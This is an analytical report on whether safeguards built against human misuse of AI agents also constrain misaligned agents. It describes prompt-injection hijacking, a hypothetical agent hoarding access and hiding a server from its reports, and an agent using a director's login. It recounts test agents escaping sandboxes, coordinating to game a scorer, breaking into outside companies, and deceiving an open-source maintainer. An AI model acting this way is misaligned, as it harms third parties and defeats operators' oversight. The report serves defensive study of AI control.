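# Which safeguards against today's agent misuse also constrain future misaligned agents

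## Misused, hijacked and misaligned agents

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that acts through tools in pursuit of a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in a repeating loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into three steps, in which the agent plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the tools available, and observes what happened. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to generate text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. Further software, called the scaffold, connects particular tools and may add a memory. The harness can also make the agent stop at checkpoints until a person approves the next step.

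Verbs like "plan" and "hide" are hard to avoid when writing about agents. This report follows Reid and colleagues, who use "plans" to mean that an agent produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. Using these verbs doesn't imply that the agent has understanding or intent.

### What an agent can touch

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers on its $100-a-month plan, and opened them to the $20 plan on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A dot can browse the web, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts its user connects. Each has its own cloud computer, can reach more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, can also work on its user's laptop (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). The December update let dots sign in to websites through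 a password manager. US subscribers on the $20 plan got Wallet, which *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes as a way to complete purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval.

OpenAI advertises dots for everyday tasks. In its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Users set the goals and define what a dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

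Meta released its rival agent, Muse, in the US on 8 September and a version for small businesses three weeks later. That version connects to services including the accounting program QuickBooks and the payments company Stripe. *Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations* (Foroudian, 2026) reports that the owner keeps approval over whatever it publishes, sends or spends. Intuit, the maker of QuickBooks, has also embedded Muse in its product, which gives entrepreneurs quick access to payments and financial services (Adams, 2026, *How Meta's Muse aids Intuit's push into small business banking*).

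An ordinary customer can now give an agent access to files, networks, accounts and money at once. Businesses are going further. OpenAI has previewed specialist agents that an employer sets up for a single job, each with its own identity and credentials, and Riley lists procurement and invoice processing among the jobs OpenAI tried internally.

### One payments agent, four ways to go wrong

Suppose a firm runs such an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, checks them against the firm's orders and pays them from the firm's bank account. Any payment over $20,000 needs the finance director's approval. The firm is the agent's operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it.

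Misuse is harm that a person directs an agent to do. For example, an accounts manager might invent a supplier, forge its invoices and tell the agent to pay them. The agent works exactly as the firm set it up to, and only the manager is being dishonest.

In a hijacking, an outsider takes over someone else's agent, usually by planting instructions in material the agent reads. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. It works because the model receives the agent's instructions and reading material together, as text. Here the outsider sends the firm an invoice containing a false notice to the agent that a genuine supplier has changed banks. The next payment to that supplier goes to the outsider. Everyone at the firm is honest, and for a while nobody there knows about the theft.

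A misaligned agent does harmful or forbidden things that nobody told it to do. It may have no larger aim. Suppose the firm tells its agent to clear every overdue invoice by Friday. One invoice, for $60,000, needs approval from the finance director, who is on a long flight. The agent finds the director's login in a shared folder and approves the payment itself. The firm did owe the money, but the agent has bypassed a control that the firm relied on. An overreaching agent like this one breaks rules to finish its assigned task and has no aim beyond it, so it stops once the invoices are paid.

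A deceptive, power-seeking agent would go further, hiding its aims while it gathers access, money or copies of itself over time. It might, for example, pay every supplier correctly and on schedule for eight months while keeping logins it no longer needs, renting a server in the firm's name, and booking the rent as a software subscription too small for anyone to query. It would leave all of this out of its weekly reports. The firm would discover the server's purpose only later, or never if it happened to replace the agent first.

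The forged invoice, the diverted payment and the $60,000 approval would look much alike in the firm's ledger, because the firm's own agent made each payment with the firm's credentials. The cases differ in who chose the harmful act and who knew about it. The deceptive agent's case also differs in timing, because the ledger would show excellent work for most of those eight months.

### Where official bodies draw the line

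In October 2026, three US agencies published a definition that separates these cases: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. It uses "SI agent", for "super intelligence", where most people write "AI agent". The limits are those that the operator imposes to define the task or to keep humans in charge, and they may be "explicit or implicit". An occurrence can qualify even if no outside party is harmed. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not end in a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the payments agent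 had tried the director's login and the password had expired, the firm would have had a near-miss.

The key term in the definition is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. According to a footnote, actions that result from prompt injection, or from a model that someone has deliberately backdoored (trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears), are *instructed*. The definition therefore covers the overreaching agent but not the hijacked payments agent or the accounts manager's fraud, whether one treats the manager as speaking for the operator or as the firm's adversary.

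A hijacking may well still be a cybersecurity incident, a term the US government has defined for years. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an AI system as the *source* of a control incident, and a system or its information as the *target* of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. A control incident can also involve no hacking, as with unauthorized financial transactions, one of the agencies' examples.

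The deceptive agent fits the definition less clearly. No one instructed it to hoard logins or rent a server, but the definition also requires "significant" actions, and an agent that waits takes mostly small ones. A firm that found the server might record it as a control incident, a near-miss or a bookkeeping error. The agencies ask organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list incident severity scores as an area for future work.

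The document is also narrower than the definition might suggest. It is voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Johnson reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) that the agencies wanted developers to harden their test environments and halt escapes from them. The agencies add only that the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy such agents, which would include a firm with a payments agent.

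Five months earlier a larger group of agencies had sorted the same troubles differently. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May together with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sets out five categories of risk:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires, or when someone steals or imitates its identity.
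- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices at set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions once at the start and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover the ways in which an agent may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world, through which one fault can spread to the rest.
- Accountability risks arise because long chains of automated decisions and scattered logs make it hard to work out what caused an outcome.

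The guidance illustrates privilege risks with an agent very like the one above. An organisation gives its procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. Security people call this pattern the confused deputy, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful agent to act for them.

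All four cases appear in the behaviour category. It covers strategic deception, prompt injection and specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. The agencies' example of specification gaming is an agent that disables security updates to keep a server running without interruption. The category's only worked scenario involves a malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agencies give deception a couple of paragraphs but no scenario, though they state that some AI systems have already shown a capacity for it.

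This is a reasonable way to sort risks for an organisation deciding what to fix. If the update agent could not delete logs, the insider's request would fail, and so would an agent that tried to delete them unasked. The grouping is not much help in telling misuse from misalignment, and the agencies did not offer it for that purpose. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a later report on a workshop held in May, groups risks differently. It separates attacks that target AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, which puts the fraudster in the same group as the overreaching agent and the hijacker in a different one.

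The October definition is the clearest of the three here because it depends on a single fact, whether a person directed the act.

### A vague order

Sometimes that question has no clear answer. Suppose a finance director tells an agent, "Get the overdue suppliers paid today, whatever it takes." The main account doesn't have enough money, so the agent transfers some from the account that holds next week's wages and pays all the suppliers.

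The director asked for a result and never mentioned the transfer. Under the US definition, it matters whether anyone directed the agent "to take the action", and the natural reading is that nobody did. Nobody had written down a rule about the wages account either, but the definition also covers implicit policies, and "do not spend the wages" is surely a firm one. On that reading, the firm has had a control incident and its agent counts as an overreaching agent.

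The reading depends on the firm's implicit policy, meaning what everyone there supposedly understood. If the director had twice used money from the wages account last year to cover a gap, the agent was arguably following custom. NIST, NSA and CISA give no test for identifying an implicit policy. They ask operators to state the task's scope and any restrictions clearly in the agent's instructions, which should make such disputes rarer but won't settle those that still occur.

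A real case from August 2026 is even harder to classify. An AI assistant in Australia, asked to book gym classes, altered the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the incident as goal misalignment and unintended behaviour, and listed ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the factors that make such acts more likely. The US definition of a control incident requires a breach of limits that the *operator* imposed, but the booking window was the gym's rule. The case therefore qualifies only if asking for a gym class implies an instruction not to tamper with the gym's system. It surely does, but the classification then depends on a limit that nobody had stated.

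One way to handle these cases is to ask what a reasonable employee with the same job, message and knowledge of the firm would have thought the message permitted. Such an employee would have called the suppliers to ask for another week, or gone back to the director. The wages transfer fails this test, so it counts as overreach. The test can mislead when the director is vague on purpose. A director who writes "whatever it takes" hoping the agent will do something the director would rather not order is misusing the agent, but nobody can tell from the message alone whether the director intended this.

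### The safeguards

Most safeguards now used on agents grew out of defences against human wrongdoers. Sandboxing runs an agent in an isolated computing environment meant to contain its effects. Least privilege gives it only the access its task needs, so a payments agent can read invoices but not a director's login. Transaction limits cap what it may spend or change, per action or per period, and software outside the agent enforces the cap. Reversible actions, such as a payment the bank holds for a day, leave people time to undo a mistake. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal person who answers for them. Attestation lets another party check a claim about what an agent is or runs on without taking the issuer's word for it. Monitoring tracks what an agent does, and sometimes the reasoning it writes out beforehand, so that a person or a program can shut it down in time. Incident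 reporting shares information about control incidents and near-misses with the people affected, governments and other operators who may have the same weakness.

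## Can one safeguard serve against both people and agents?

Operators already pay for most of these safeguards because of fraudsters and hackers. If the same safeguards also constrained misaligned agents, a firm would get that protection at little extra cost, without first having to decide how likely such agents are. Several groups of researchers have made similar arguments, though they start from quite different concerns.

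Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue most directly in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the defences people need against misuse, such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure, will also protect against misaligned AI. However, they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They recommend that organisations running AI systems use ideas from older branches of engineering, including least privilege, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold.

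*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes to an agent from changes to its surroundings, much as driving lessons change the driver while traffic lights and speed cameras change the road. The paper proposes more of the second kind for agents. It describes two of its proposals as "most useful for cases of misuse or misalignment": oversight layers, which detect when an agent needs outside intervention and let someone intervene, and rollbacks, which undo what an agent has done. In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to alignment researchers, Chan presented such tools as a backup plan in case training doesn't carry over to situations the developer never foresaw, or competition pushes companies to release agents too early.

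Google DeepMind's plan, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), has a similar backup. The researchers first try to train a model that pursues the intended goals. Then they assume the training has failed and treat the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who may be working against the firm. The tools for this second line of defence, including access control, logging and monitoring, come largely from computer security. However, the researchers still treat misuse and misalignment separately, because they think defences against bad people differ significantly from defences against bad AI.

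### The argument in four premises

The case for relying on one set of safeguards needs four premises:

1. A harmful act requires the same means whoever intends it: access, money, computing power and a network connection.
2. A safeguard that limits those means need not know why anyone wants them.
3. The strength of the safeguard does not depend on who is pushing against it.
4. The safeguard is in place wherever the agent acts.

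If all four are true, a safeguard that an operator installed against misuse also constrains a misaligned agent.

The payments agent example shows the appeal of using one safeguard against both people and agents. Suppose the firm's bank holds every payment above $20,000 until the finance director confirms it by phone. The bank would then hold a $45,000 payment on a forged invoice, and a payment of the same size to a supplier whose bank details an outsider has changed. The agent that found the director's login could no longer make its $60,000 payment with the login alone. The director might still believe the forged invoice, but a person would see each of these payments before the money leaves. The bank's software applies the hold without any information about who is behaving badly.

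It does almost nothing about the deceptive agent, whose server rent never comes near $20,000.

### Harm that needs no extra access

The premise about means holds for theft and for gathering power. In Chan's example, an agent trying to scam someone online has to contact the victim and arrange the transfer, and it achieves nothing if everyone refuses to deal with it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the point more broadly. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and they would rather stop capable systems from acquiring power than rely on alignment to make powerful systems safe.

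Some other harm requires only the access an agent needs for its job. If the payments agent also writes the firm's cash forecast, it could slightly overstate next month's income and lead the director into a bad loan. No limit on access would stop this, because the firm gave the agent the spreadsheet and asked it to write the forecast. Shah and colleagues illustrate misalignment with a similar case, in which a system gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny even though it knows they are wrong.

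An agent might also get what it needs through a person, for example by persuading a clerk to copy a file that the agent itself has no permission to copy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a comparison between British guidance on human insiders and a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for a developer called RobotCorp. The safety case left out the possibility that an AI might influence employees for the worse or help an outsider get into the company's systems.

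Firms have always had employees who use legitimate access to do bad work, and they deal with this by checking the work. An auditor can compare the cash forecast with signed orders, whether a person or an agent wrote it. So the best reply to the objection is to add a different safeguard that inspects results. This works as long as the checker can tell good work from bad. Matching an invoice to an order is easy, but finding a deliberate weakness in a large piece of software may not be. Shah and colleagues expect oversight to get harder the further a system's abilities exceed its overseer's.

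### Limits, fear and suspicious requests

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes controlling an AI's motivations from controlling the options open to it. Limits control options, so almost by definition they work without anyone knowing the motive. A spending cap, for example, blocks the same payment whether it comes from a thief, a hijacked agent or an agent that is trying too hard.

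However, the person who sets the cap usually assumes a particular motive. A threshold of $20,000 makes sense against thieves, who tend to want a lot of money soon, but an agent that wants a cheap server for several years would never reach it. To constrain that agent, the firm would need a different limit, perhaps a ban on opening any new subscription, however small.

Many safeguards against people work without limiting what they can do, some of them by deterrence. The accounts manager who forges invoices risks losing a job and going to prison, and Chan and colleagues count discouraging misuse among the benefits of identity binding. An agent has no job or liberty to lose. Chan and colleagues note that people can describe legal threats and social norms to an agent, but that it is unclear how reliably it will respond.

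Deterrence can still work indirectly, because an operator who has to pay for the damage an agent does has a good reason to restrict and monitor it. This probably addresses much of the risk from overreaching agents, whose misdeeds tend to be discovered. It is weaker against a deceptive agent, since the operator may think that everything is going well.

A third group of safeguards looks for signs of bad intent. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* surveys the techniques in use when GPT-4 was a leading model. Developers trained models to decline dangerous requests, filtered what users typed and what models wrote back, and warned or banned users whose requests kept triggering the filters. These techniques all assume that something in the conversation looks bad, so they may miss cases like the overreaching payments agent, which had received a proper request.

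People can exploit this weakness too. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), filters and refusals work best on a single harmful request and far less well when the harm emerges over a long series of actions. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails to steal passwords. The criminal can ask a model to gather public information about an employee and then, separately, to write a persuasive email. A model given only the second request can't tell whether the email is meant for fraud or marketing.

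One remedy is to judge an agent's actions as they accumulate. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for assessing a model's intent only once, at the start of a test that went wrong. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports his proposal that overseers should reconsider which tools an agent may use, and whether it should continue, whenever a long task gives it new capabilities. This review would apply both to an agent used by a criminal and to one that overreaches on its own.

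Changing a model's motives may also help with both problems at once. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes small add-ons, trained on artificial text based on a written set of principles, for a model with four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The training text included no harmful requests and no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its own rules. The add-ons still defended against jailbreaks and improved the model's results on tests for misalignment. This is encouraging, though four billion parameters is tiny for a language model. An operator who relies on this method must also trust that the change in the model's behaviour will last, whereas a limit such as the bank's hold works even if the model behaves terribly.

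### A faulty user and a faulty model

When a person misuses an agent, the provider can close that person's account without affecting other users' agents. If the fault is in the model, every agent built on it may have the same fault, and closing an account removes only one of them. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) estimates that fewer than 0.1% of human employees are insider threats, whereas close to all of a company's internal AI agents could be.

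A safeguard that works well on people can fail on agents, because copies of one model may make the same mistakes. Firms often require two employees to approve a large payment. Suppose a firm uses two agents instead, each of which approves one bad payment in 100. If their errors are independent, both approve the same bad payment one time in 10,000. If they are copies of one model and the same invoices fool them both, the rate is still one in 100, and the second approval adds no protection. Real pairs of agents would fall somewhere between these figures.

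A firm can strengthen the second approval by having a different model, or a person, give it. Shah and colleagues consider a worse case, in which a model monitoring another deliberately fails to report the other's misbehaviour. They suggest planting examples of misbehaviour that the monitor can't distinguish from real ones. They also suggest rewording the monitored model's output before the monitor reads it, so that hidden signals between the two are less likely to get through.

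Attacks by people can also hit many agents at once. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan imagines several businesses that manage their stock with an agent from the same AI company. An attacker plants one malicious instruction on a supplier's website and hijacks all their agents. The suggested remedies include circuit breakers that temporarily restrict agents during an emergency, and a system for pooling anonymous reports of agents' behaviour across companies. Both would be useful whether the agents misbehaved because of an attacker or because of a shared flaw from training. A shared flaw gives defenders one advantage, because a developer who finds it in one copy knows to suspect the rest.

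Then there is the matter of ability. A misaligned agent can use everything its model can do, which sounds like a far stronger opponent than an ordinary fraudster. But a fraudster with an agent can use the same model. A safeguard that holds against skilled criminals with good agents has already faced most of what the model can do. I would put more weight on this reply than on any other in defence of the argument, but that is no reason to

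 stretch it. A criminal has to get past the model's refusals, which a misaligned agent does not. And the most capable models are usually ones that developers haven't released, so no criminal has yet tested a safeguard with them.

An agent may also know how a safeguard works, perhaps because it helped to write the code. Security testers already allow for such opponents. Shah and colleagues suggest giving testers full knowledge of the defences, to make up for the extra effort a real attacker might invest. For misalignment, they propose a control evaluation, in which testers prompt or retrain the model to attempt harm and see how far it gets. This directly measures how well a safeguard works against the model. Even for misuse, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across the many real uses of AI.

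An agent's patience is harder to test for. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that has learned a subtly wrong version of its organisation's goals. Such an agent seems loyal, passes its audits and does valuable work until circumstances change. The survey concludes that no test before release can detect it. This follows from the definition, which requires the agent to behave well in tests, so it isn't evidence of how common such agents are. Still, the description fits the payments agent with the secret server.

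It is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. Eight months of perfect payments would look like proof of that reliability. They answer that deception is an engineering problem, and that defenders can examine a model's internals and use AI to help detect it.

Both sides can cite events from 2026. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, then sought a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers. They also describe agents that communicated with each other despite restrictions, so the worry about many copies acting together is no longer hypothetical. But Hugging Face's *Security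 incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI with much of the work of detecting the intrusion. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people must be able to see what agents do in order to contain them, and that detection is still falling behind what agents can do.

The premise about strength therefore holds only in a weaker form. A safeguard that stops a capable, well-informed and patient attacker should also stop an equally capable agent, provided the safeguard doesn't depend on other copies of that agent.

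### Inside the laboratory

Account bans and checks on customers apply to the people who use an AI company's products. They can't stop a model that acts before it has any customers, while its developer is testing it or using it to write code. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, there was no customer to ban. OpenAI said the models behind it included one it had not yet released, KQED reported.

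This objection is about where companies put safeguards, and they can put them elsewhere. A developer can restrict and log its own agents at least as easily as its customers' agents. Shah and colleagues point out that developers may even be able to restrict agents more tightly than staff, because agents do narrower jobs. A coding agent might manage with permission to read the internet and write to a short list of sites, but a human programmer could not, because they do many different tasks.

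It is less certain that companies will build these safeguards. Chan expects them to build spending limits and undo functions without government help, because customers want agents they can control. Customers are less likely to choose an agent for its effect on the wider economy, so companies have weaker incentives to protect against systemic risk. Incentives are probably also weaker for safeguards inside a laboratory, since most customers never learn whether they exist.

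Another reply is to defend the possible targets. Email filters and well-secured servers protect their owners whether a person or an agent sends the attack. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face investigated the intrusion into its systems without knowing which model was responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan develop this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They call it resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, better screening of synthetic biology orders would help against a biological attack whether or not AI played a part in it.

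They acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. Making them more resilient takes money and cooperation from many bodies at once, which they say the US federal government has not been good at organising. Resilience also does little for a firm harmed by its own agent, because an agent such as the payments agent already has access to the firm's invoices and bank account.

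### Agents far more capable than people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that barriers of this kind would fail against a much more capable AI. They explain why in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI buried in concrete that no one ever contacts would be safe but useless. To get anything from it, someone has to let it affect the world, if only by talking to one person. If that person then builds a miraculous technology to the AI's design, they will be carrying out steps they don't understand, and the AI will in effect be acting through them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that companies are connecting their models to the internet and to people's email rather than trying to box them.

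The objection is strongest where people can't check an agent's output. It is much less persuasive for a payments agent, whose output is a list of transfers that a clerk can compare with orders. Safety also comes in degrees, and an agent that can make only small, reversible payments is safer than one that controls the whole account. But people also want advanced AI for research and engineering, where the objection is serious.

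Shah and colleagues don't claim to have an answer for arbitrarily capable systems. They expect AI systems to eventually escape traditional sandboxes, and suggest cutting a model off from other systems except through a very narrow connection. Their plan assumes that capabilities won't jump too far at once, which would give developers a chance to test and repair defences at each stage. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* concedes that if progress is sudden enough, people might resemble medieval knights facing nuclear weapons, but adds that this outcome is far from guaranteed.

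Safeguards can be worth having against the agents of the next few years even if they would fail against a vastly more capable one. But nobody has shown at what level of capability they would begin to fail, so a safeguard's success against one model is only weak evidence that it would work against a far stronger successor.

### Six questions for each safeguard

The sections below give each safeguard one of three verdicts. It *carries over* if it constrains a misaligned agent as well as a human wrongdoer. It *carries over if rebuilt* if it could do so after a change in its design or location. It *works only on people* if it depends on something an agent lacks, such as a fear of prison. Six questions decide between them:

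- **Does it work without the agent's cooperation?** An instruction never to approve its own payments is only as good as the agent's obedience. A hold at the bank does not depend on the agent at all.
- **Does it rely on a person fearing punishment?** If so, it may still influence the operator, but someone has to discover the harm and trace it to the operator first.
- **Must the bad purpose be visible?** A filter for suspicious requests is no help when the request is proper and the agent's way of fulfilling it is not.
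- **Does it hold against a patient adversary as capable as the model?** Such an adversary may know the safeguard's design, and can spend months staying just below every threshold.
- **Does it hold when many copies fail together?** A second approval from a copy of the same agent may be worth very little, and a human reviewer who can handle one alarm may not be able to handle a thousand.
- **Is it installed where the agent acts?** A customer's spending cap has no effect on the same model while its developer is still testing it.

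## Sandboxing

Long before AI agents existed, programmers used sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, mostly to run code they had no reason to trust, such as an email attachment or a stranger's plug-in. If the code is malicious, it damages a disposable copy of a computer instead of the real one.

An agent's sandbox usually surrounds its tools, not the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released free software for this in 2025 and explains the arrangement in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. The model runs outside the sandbox and writes a command. The harness, also outside, sends the command in and returns the result to the model. The sandbox therefore limits what the agent's commands can touch, but not what the model writes to the people who read its output. A payments agent could still slant a cash forecast, even if the sandbox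 were excellent.

AISI classifies isolation by what it restricts. Tool isolation limits which tools the agent can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the agent from taking over the computer that the sandbox runs on. Network isolation controls what the agent can reach beyond that computer, including the internet.

### Grades of isolation

The lightest form of host isolation is a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the machine. Containers use few resources and start quickly, so a developer can run thousands at once. But they all share the kernel, the core of the machine's operating system, and a flaw in the kernel can expose everything else on the machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system. An agent that takes over a virtual machine still has to get past the software that runs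 it. AISI provides virtual machines for its high-risk tests. An operator can also give the agent a separate physical computer. This is the most expensive and awkward option, but without a network connection, the agent's commands can reach very little.

An operator can restrict an agent's network access by blocking all outbound traffic, allowing only approved destinations (an allowlist), or sending all traffic through a gateway that records each request and can refuse it. Operators often combine these methods. The payments agent needs its mailbox, the firm's order records and the bank, so the firm could allow those three connections, block all others and log the traffic at a gateway.

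This works well against some hijackings. For example, an outsider's invoice might contain a hidden instruction to upload the firm's supplier list to an unfamiliar website. The gateway would block the connection even if the agent tried to comply.

When AISI released its toolkit, it was mainly worried about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, and was still researching defences against misaligned models that might attack their own sandboxes. A year later, agents under test at several organisations were acting on real systems outside their sandboxes. At OpenAI, the agents broke through the sandbox boundary. In Anthropic's tests, someone had left it open by mistake, and at AISI, the testers had opened it on purpose.

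### The boundary that broke

ExploitGym tests hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a known software flaw and has to build a working attack that uses it. The agent then submits a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran its agents in isolated environments with no direct internet access, but they could install the packages that programming work often requires from an internal software store, which many agents shared.

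OpenAI traced the trouble back to the spring. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note in the store asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them. By the end of the month some had used the store to reach the internet, and in late June agents gained administrator control of it. Their traffic knocked the store offline on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the flaws it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, without having grasped what earlier alerts meant. The next six days went as follows:

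- **8 July:** Agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt store, using a flaw that nobody had known about. They also set up a new message board inside it.
- **9 July:** Two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls refused to let one of them onto the internet, and it got around them through the store.
- **10 July:** An agent found working logins for 14 Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and posted them for the others.
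- **11 July:** Agents got into the live systems that run Hugging Face's service and started executing their own commands there.
- **12 July:** Less than 13 hours after gaining control of a single process, they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines.
- **13 July:** They copied private source code, and the intrusion ended.

The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect the agents to the break-in until 20 July.

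Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. Both ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure everything the models could do, and the tests lacked the instructions and automatic review that come with its products.

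METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two investigators to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they had to work on a problem.

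The two investigations differ somewhat on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could get past its checks. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They hesitated to hand the flags in because they expected the scorer to read their records and check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

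The break-in also went beyond what the best public evidence had shown models could do. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that, in tests from March 2026, every successful escape relied on a flaw that was already public.

### The boundary that was missing

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and reported on 30 July that models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It traced all three cases to a test environment run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for it. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a batch of runs the review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

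Each of the four tests gave Claude a fictional scenario and a piece of secret information to retrieve from another machine. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic (2026) described what followed:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and Claude used a login leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
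- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to outsiders, then stopped once it worked out that they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that record, it usually kept going.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and found that it couldn't.

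None of these models had to escape from anything, so the incidents show very little about the strength of a properly closed sandbox. They do show how much can depend on one setting, particularly one that belongs to another company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

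The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse, because a model that has been told it is offline has some reason to mistake a real website for part of the simulation. But Anthropic doesn't accept this as a full excuse for Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they weren't. When researchers edited the record to make the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

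### The boundary that was open on purpose

In AISI's tests in late July, a working sandbox of virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, and no agent tried to break out. But the testers had connected the agents to the internet so that the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The testers had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

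AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

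Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution. This may have pushed it towards other methods, as at OpenAI, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents not to contact or deceive people, because it thought models trained to behave well didn't need such instructions. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

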